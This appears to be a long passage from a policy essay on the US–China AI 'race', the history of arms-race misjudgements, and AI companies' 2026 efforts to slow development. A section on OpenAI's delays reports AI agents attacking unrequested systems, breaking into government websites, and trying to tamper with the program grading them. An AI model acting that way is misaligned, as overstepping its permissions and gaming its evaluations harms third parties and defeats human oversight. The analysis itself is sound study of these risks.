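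People have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight limits on chip exports so that China stays behind. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. When companies can use the premise of a race to support whatever they already want, it is reasonable to ask how carefully anyone has checked it.

This history does not make the claim false. Some of its promoters clearly believed it, including researchers who gave up well-paid work because they thought AI was dangerous. The Air Force had an interest in high forecasts of Soviet missiles, and the Soviet Union did eventually build a great many. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder also supported two research centres that, according to the article, helped shape the export controls. This possible conflict of interest seems to count in the article's favour,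 because the article criticises its funder's allies.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the way the two governments behave. They say it is far from clear that the countries are racing, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. China's public statements and actions do not clearly suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump approved the sale of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended it by arguing that AI progress had plateaued, which the events of 2026 have shown to be wrong.

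The decision to sell H200s is still good evidence about what the administration believed. A government that thought the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the world would be very unlikely to sell its rival the main thing needed to build it. China's behaviour suggests that its leaders don't believe this either. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu have published the weights of their leading models, the numbers needed to run them, so American companies can download them free. If Chinese leaders thought these models were close to a decisive weapon, they would have strong reason to stop the releases. German physicists who kept publishing in the early 1940s gave a similar clue. The Chinese releases are only a clue, because a company that is behind has good commercial reasons to give its models away, and the government could change the rules quickly.

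### The case that the race is real

Ferguson describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. He thinks the United States has entered a period like 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Mythos, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in 2026, found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months. Ferguson argues that until then, Chinese leaders have good reason to fear an attack on their computer systems and might try to strike first.

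Ferguson thinks they would most likely put pressure on Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might be able to do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and daring the United States to resist. He wants the two governments to avoid this danger by negotiating limits on AI, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

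Ferguson has little evidence about Chinese intentions and relies largely on what Xi Jinping "might reasonably" suppose, much as Arthur Compton in 1942 judged German progress by what he would have done himself. He also quotes Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for "national strategic assets". That sounds more like a government worried about its security than one running a crash programme. Ferguson's evidence about American behaviour is stronger. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced an "AI acceleration strategy", and the White House says its aim is dominance.

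Dario Amodei's argument does not require China to be racing already. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies should develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, urged the United States "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It also called for action against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. The argument assumes that Chinese companies would catch up if nobody held them back, and that an authoritarian government with very powerful AI would be dangerous. Both assumptions are plausible even if Beijing has no plan for superintelligence.

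Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also doubt that China would do nothing while the United States gained a decisive advantage. The argument for a lead therefore depends on whether its holder would use the extra time carefully.

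The best evidence for a race comes from the Chinese laboratories. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to reach AGI. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a short notice of an NBC News report, says that Alibaba has also publicly embraced superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but do not yet think much about superintelligence.

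Chinese researchers also disagree about the route to AGI more than most American researchers do. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to AGI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, think that real AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that people might be unable to understand or control a superintelligence, and wanted safety to come first. The political economist Dongsheng Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and anyone who thinks the leader's approach will end badly has little reason to try to catch up.

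### Whether second place matters, and what would happen without the rival

A Chinese company that matches an American model within a year has not lost much if AI keeps improving steadily. Coming second would be far worse if AI began to improve itself so quickly that the leader pulled away. If AI doubled the speed of the leader's research, the leader would make what used to be a year's progress in six months, and a follower whose own research had not sped up would fall further behind every month. But followers can use AI in their research too, and they can copy or steal the leader's ideas. The lead would become decisive only if it grew faster than followers could shrink it in these ways.

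The leader would also have to turn a better model into power over other countries before the follower caught up. Rendall and colleagues describe a dispute over this. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such attempts. Neither side has much evidence, since nobody has built a superintelligence. That uncertainty is a reason for concern, but it does not justify confident claims that second place would be fatal.

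If China disappeared, the American companies would still be competing with one another for customers, staff and investors, and most of the spending would probably continue. Competition with China seems to have more effect on how much caution the government asks for. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary reviews of new models, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version on 2 June.

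Even without an American rival, China would have economic reasons to develop AI. But its companies would probably move more slowly, because they have learned so much from American ones. Anthropic claims that some of them train directly on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. An American slowdown would then slow China too, at least at first, which is the opposite of what the usual argument for racing assumes. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but it would shrink as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

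On this evidence, the two countries are in a real commercial and military competition over AI, and some of their companies are seriously pursuing AGI. A race between the two governments to build superintelligence is still unproven, and most talk of one has come from the American side.

### How the belief could make itself true

This case fits the security dilemma well. Some Americans expect China to race, so they restrict its supply of chips and resist rules that might slow American companies. Chinese officials see the United States as wanting to dominate China and trying to keep it weak. They could respond by pooling computing power, ending the publication of model weights and putting the best laboratories under state direction. Americans who had predicted a secret, centralised Chinese programme would then see one and believe they had been right.

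There is good evidence for the first two steps. In an article published by Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, Cai Cuihong of Fudan says three successive American administrations have treated China as their most important competitor in AI. The article notes that the second Trump administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models altogether. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the American Action Plan came out. The plan begins by stating that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in ...". A Chinese participant told a meeting there that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

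So far there is no evidence for the later steps. Rendall and colleagues warn that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story becomes widely believed, but they do not say that China has started racing. The belief has been common in Washington for years, yet Chinese companies were still publishing their models in the summer of 2026. Either Chinese leaders have been harder to provoke than the theory suggests, or they did not think superintelligence was near enough to be worth a crash programme. If the second explanation is correct, the danger will grow as they become more convinced that superintelligence is possible.

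An American sprint could then make a Chinese one more likely, so Americans using the rule to decide whether to sprint cannot treat the chance of a Chinese sprint as fixed.

### Two summits and an essay

By autumn 2026, Chinese officials were talking much more openly about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers described. In September, China published the third version of its AI safety framework. It names loss of control as a risk, according to the policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe, whom Zhang (张, 2026) quotes in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* ("What should we do if AI has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity?"). But that same month, The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) said that Beijing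 had dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" and was more worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

Xi visited Washington later that month. The two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. In public, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), the reverse of the roles one would expect from the race story. They agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough but cited analysts who thought such working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

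The dialogue's name could easily mislead. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. A future historian searching American documents from these months for "super intelligence" would find many uses of the term, many of them referring to ordinary AI.

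On 16 November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

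The essay calls for red lines that nobody may cross and for room for industry to experiment, but not for slowing down. It attacks countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs, which plainly means the United States. It suggests starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. Some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

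Taken at face value, the essay makes a deliberate Chinese race to superintelligence look less likely in the near term, since a government that fears losing control has a reason to be careful. It also suggests that at least some people close to the leadership now take an intelligence explosion seriously. An agreement requires that belief, because nobody negotiates over a danger they consider imaginary, but a race requires it too. For example, the American physicists who first feared the atomic bomb in 1939 were also the first to ask for one.

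Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government published only a brief account of the talks. BigGo Finance also reports that the United States tightened limits on AI chip exports just before the summit.

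These talks are a better start than Bohr achieved in 1944, when neither Roosevelt nor Churchill would approach Stalin, but they have not yet produced any limits. A channel for reporting incidents depends on each side choosing to disclose its own accidents, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its laboratories.

### What can be counted

In 1961, American analysts could settle the argument over Soviet missiles by photographing launch sites. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. A model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and keep in any data centre, without leaving anything a satellite could see.

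Hardware is easier to track. Training a leading model takes a very large number of advanced chips. Most of these come from a few factories in Taiwan, and the machines that make them come from one Dutch company. The data centres that house the chips are large and use a lot of electricity. Each government could therefore use chip sales, construction and power supply to estimate the most computing power the other might have, and so roughly how large a secret project could be. The British made a similar estimate in 1909, when they counted Germany's slipways to work out how many battleships it could build at once.

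Britain's mistake in 1909 also shows the weakness of this method, which reveals capacity but not how it is used. A company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one month and train a new model the next. Inspectors with access to a data centre could learn more, perhaps by checking records of how its operators used the chips. But governments would have to let them into buildings that hold commercial and military secrets. The Soviet Union was unwilling to open its biological laboratories in this way, and in 2001 the United States rejected inspections of its own.

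Published models also provide evidence. Anyone can download and test Kimi K3, so Americans know far more about leading Chinese models than they knew about Soviet missiles. Chinese officials can learn less about American models with private weights, and neither side can test a model the other hasn't released. If Chinese companies stopped publishing, American analysts would lose much of their information when they needed it most.

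Hardware will also become a poorer guide as software improves. Suppose a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number each year. After three years it would take 12,500, which would be much easier to hide. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement that relies on counting chips will work best in its first years.

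A decision to race might leave even less evidence. If the Chinese government ordered its largest companies to devote their existing data centres to one project, they would not need to build anything new. Such an order could be as hard to detect as the secret Soviet Moon decree of 1964. American analysts would have to look for indirect signs, such as customers losing access to computing power, researchers from rival companies moving to the same city, or laboratories ceasing to publish, as American physicists did in 1940.

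## Competition among AI companies and the people who tried to slow it

The leading AI companies watch one another closely and have often changed their plans because of what a rival did. Since 2023, outsiders, company directors, employees and eventually chief executives have tried to slow this competition. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back work on new models, though forecasters think Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

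### How rivals changed each other's plans

OpenAI was founded as a response to DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that there was almost no chance of stopping humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. Musk's later lawsuit against the company made the email public, along with one from 2016 in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

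OpenAI's leaders knew they might be starting a race. In the company's 2018 charter, they worried that the last stages of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. They promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the project was careful enough.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, held back the first version of its model Claude after finishing its training in the spring of 2022. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had used Claude for safety research first and released it only when the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. According to a 2023 account in The Atlantic, OpenAI's leaders still hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022, after rumours spread inside the company that Anthropic was building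 a chatbot. OpenAI had no way to know how long Anthropic would keep the chatbot private.

ChatGPT in turn hurried Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance". In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

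Competition also affected the companies' safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

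These statements are good evidence that the companies respond to one another, but weaker evidence that competition left them no choice, because a company that wants to release a product early or loosen a rule can nearly always point to a rival.

### Losing customers and losing for good

Most of these reactions were about customers, staff and investors. A company that releases a chatbot three months late can win its customers back with a better one. But TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic's pitch to investors predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That has not happened so far. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart (reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).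 He wrote that their lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months.

Automated research could still make a lead permanent. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this as a reason to expect AI in 2027 that can replace a company's whole research staff.

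But if everyone's research doubled in speed, a follower three months behind would reach the leader's present level in six weeks. Amodei says this kind of acceleration is starting across the industry, which makes a permanent lead less likely than if it were happening at one company. For now, the companies are racing because staying ahead is valuable, but nobody has shown that there is a point at which one of them wins for good.

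### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. The institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted a public pause that outsiders could verify and that covered all the main developers, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly.

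No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but the company continued other work. Google merged its two main AI laboratories that month and put them to work on a new model, Gemini. Musk, who had signed the letter, had registered his own AI company, xAI, two weeks before it appeared.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had no good use for the time. He writes that that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares using them to study alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

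This is a reasonable objection to a pause for alignment research, but the signers also wanted time for laboratories to agree on shared safety rules and for governments to build oversight. That work did not require stronger models, and much of it remained undone three years later. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

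The letter probably changed public debate more than it changed any laboratory's plans. That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war, and in November Britain held the first international summit on AI safety. ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed many people anyway, so the letter was only partly responsible for the change.

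### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the company in 2023 and had a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

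The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's dismissal was an attempt to slow AI down, as people often describe it. Helen Toner, one of the directors, had recently co-written a paper that praised Anthropic for holding Claude back and criticised the rush that followed ChatGPT. She later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. However, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman and favoured slower development, also said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific safety dispute.

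The directors' authority had little effect once the staff refused to accept their decision. Gorbachev had a similar problem with the Soviet biological weapons programme, but his officials lied to him, whereas OpenAI's employees opposed the board openly. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

If OpenAI's board had refused to reinstate Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft. A few months of disruption might have slowed them, but Google was about to release Gemini, and Anthropic was training its next models. The directors could have had more influence if they had explained their reasons immediately and won over some of the senior researchers beforehand.

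### Resignations

Several people who left AI companies over safety went on to start or join competitors. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and then regretted it, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up their team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

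These departures may have improved safety research at the companies that gained the researchers, but they did not reduce the number of competitors. Amodei's departure is the clearest example. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have had one fewer rival in 2022, but the industry would have done less safety research. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

Others left AI companies so they could speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he thought he would lose his shares as a result. After journalists reported on these agreements, the company stopped enforcing them. He later founded the AI Futures Project. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). More than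 100 protesters called for a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors.

Most of those who resigned do not seem to have slowed the work by leaving, like Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos. A company can usually replace one researcher. The 2023 threat to quit OpenAI worked because nearly all the employees joined it, but they were trying to bring back a chief executive. No comparable share of a company's staff has yet threatened to leave unless the company slows down.

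### OpenAI's delays in 2026

OpenAI first slowed down because its own models misbehaved. In the summer of 2026, a group of its AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program that was grading their work. Amodei writes that the agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective".

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without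 permission.

A week later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

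OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got a replacement within weeks. Competitors kept releasing models in the meantime. Meta introduced its Muse Wonder models on 12 October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. These releases came too soon after OpenAI's decision to be much of a response to it.

OpenAI's decision is evidence that a company can hold back a finished model during intense competition. But it was easier than many other safety decisions would be, because the fault that worried the safety team also made the product worse. Businesses do not want an agent that ignores its instructions. It would be harder to hold back a model that obeyed its users perfectly but could help them build a weapon.

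### The three dismissed researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

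The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, but that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the records of the investigation, and both could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing something useful for safety, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Either way, employees who fear for their jobs will tell outside evaluators less, and those evaluators learn much of what they know from staff.

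In mid-November OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations assess its safety work from inside the company. The four organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information. The dismissals may have added to the pressure for this arrangement, but Anthropic had already accepted embedded evaluators, and the White House had urged the industry to take similar steps.

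### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. He wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

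Amodei had explained his general reasons in September. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and he feared it could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The attacks by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him, and he thought every company should act as if they had happened to it. A more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He believed an extra year or two before the most dangerous capabilities arrived could greatly reduce the risk.

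Amodei (2026) still opposes stopping AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build powerful AI safely.

Amodei's strategy depends on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company spread to others. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators a few weeks after Anthropic did, which is consistent with this, although the White House was also asking for them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds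 up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are far too low.

At the same time, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next.

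Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay gives up nearly half of Anthropic's lead. Investors did not seem worried, since the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that shareholders will always punish a company for slowing down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for later stages of training anyway. The reassignment of staff makes this less likely, but the public evidence does not rule it out.

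### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect with its computer model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by a median of only two to three days, and adds that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still test new methods with help from their existing models. They lose only the extra help the next model would have given them during those six weeks. When training starts in January, they can also use what they have learned since November, so the new model should be better than the one they would have started training in November.

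A rough calculation, much simpler than the Project's model, shows how a delay to the next AI model could translate into lost research progress. Suppose the next model would make research 6 per cent faster than the current one does. A 42-day delay would then lose about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06). If the next model would make research 50 per cent faster, the same delay would lose 21 days. The result depends heavily on how much better each new model is at research than the last one, and on how much progress requires large training runs rather than smaller experiments.

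Waiting before using a new model for research has a larger effect, because a company has to wait again after every model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same AI Futures model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence (ASI). Amodei has proposed that the law require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Who estimated it |
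|---|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI that can take over all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait after each model | AI that can take over all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
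| 60–90-day wait after each model | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait after each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Even the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about 120 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures comes close to the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The two sets of estimates also come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

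The figure of two to three days covers only the late start of the training run. It leaves out the transfer of more than 100 people away from building models, which could slow Anthropic's research more than the late start does. It also leaves out the benefit of better security. Anthropic gets the full six weeks to strengthen its defences before there are new weights to steal.

The estimate also leaves out how rivals might respond. If they copied the delay exactly and kept doing research, each would also lose only a few days. Their response would matter more if one company's short delay made longer ones acceptable to all of them. If they ignored it, a longer delay by Anthropic alone would stop helping once the runner-up caught up, because the date on which somebody built a dangerous system would then depend on the runner-up.

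Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants American companies to pause as soon as possible while their government seeks an international agreement. Amodei expects careful work and a shorter slowdown to be enough. They disagree about pausing mostly because they disagree about how long the safety problem will take to solve.

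### The obstacles to slowing down together

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would prefer to slow down together with others. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman discussed a voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. On the day Amodei announced his delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

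American competition law makes such coordination risky, because it forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a classic violation. Good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among its members by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A pause in training differs from a ban on bidding, but a company's lawyers would have good reason to worry.

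On 18 September 2026, some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Less than a week earlier, in his September essay, Amodei had called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He had asked for a narrow exemption for talks on safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

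Public statements alone are a weak basis for such a claim, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than similar behaviour by competitors to allege an agreement. Each company can still slow down by itself, but the suit gives executives a reason to avoid the detailed private talks that a joint slowdown would require. In November most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limits itself, since companies do not need to agree with one another to obey a law.

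Competitors also need a way to tell whether the others have slowed down. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for his company's pretraining loss, which AI companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pachocki suggested that each company promise not to go below a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

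The measure has serious faults. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits but think other proposals would work better, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would score badly at predicting ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Pretraining loss also does not measure the effects of the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make its models much more capable at that stage without cheating or breaking any promise about pretraining.

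## What studies of many cases show

Historical cases tend to become famous because they make good stories, so the famous ones may be a poor sample. People are more likely to remember a false alarm that led to a crash programme than a correct estimate that led to a sensible decision. Studies of many cases can partly correct for this, but most don't measure decisions to build or stop a dangerous technology.

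### The argument from two mistaken races

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* draws its lessons for AI mainly from the atomic bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, he argues, able and well-meaning people helped to build terrible weapons because they feared a totalitarian rival that had decided against a sprint. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, worked seventy-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND. He and another young analyst did not join its generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. Belfield sees the same urgency and sense of mission in people who worry about AI, and fears they will one day call for an American sprint in response to an imaginary Chinese one.

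He advises people to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint themselves. He also warns against secrecy, which helped both mistakes persist. According to Ellsberg, officials stopped Joseph Rotblat from telling colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos by threatening to deport him. He urges scientists not to give up their power too easily, since neither sprint could have succeeded without them.

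One reader objected that Belfield based his lessons on two cases that fitted them and mentioned contrary cases only briefly. Belfield agreed that the essay could not show which mistake was more common. He had wanted to give AI researchers a memorable cautionary tale, and he hoped someone else would count how often each mistake occurred.

That is a fair aim, but a story with the opposite moral would be just as easy to remember. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviets would most likely get the atomic bomb in 1953, and President Truman thought they never would. They got it in 1949. But one of Belfield's contrary cases partly supports him. He suggests that the dreadnought programme was perhaps a case of correct intelligence, but the scare of 1909 was a false alarm about how fast Germany was building.

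Another reader objected that the argument relies on hindsight, because scepticism is not obviously the right response when nobody knows what an enemy is doing and Hitler might get the bomb first. Belfield replied that the scientists had arguably been right to act on what they knew. But accurate information would still have been useful in 1942 and 1957, and the build-ups continued after the truth came out. A shorter version of the argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also accepts that some sprints are justified and that some mistaken ones do little harm.

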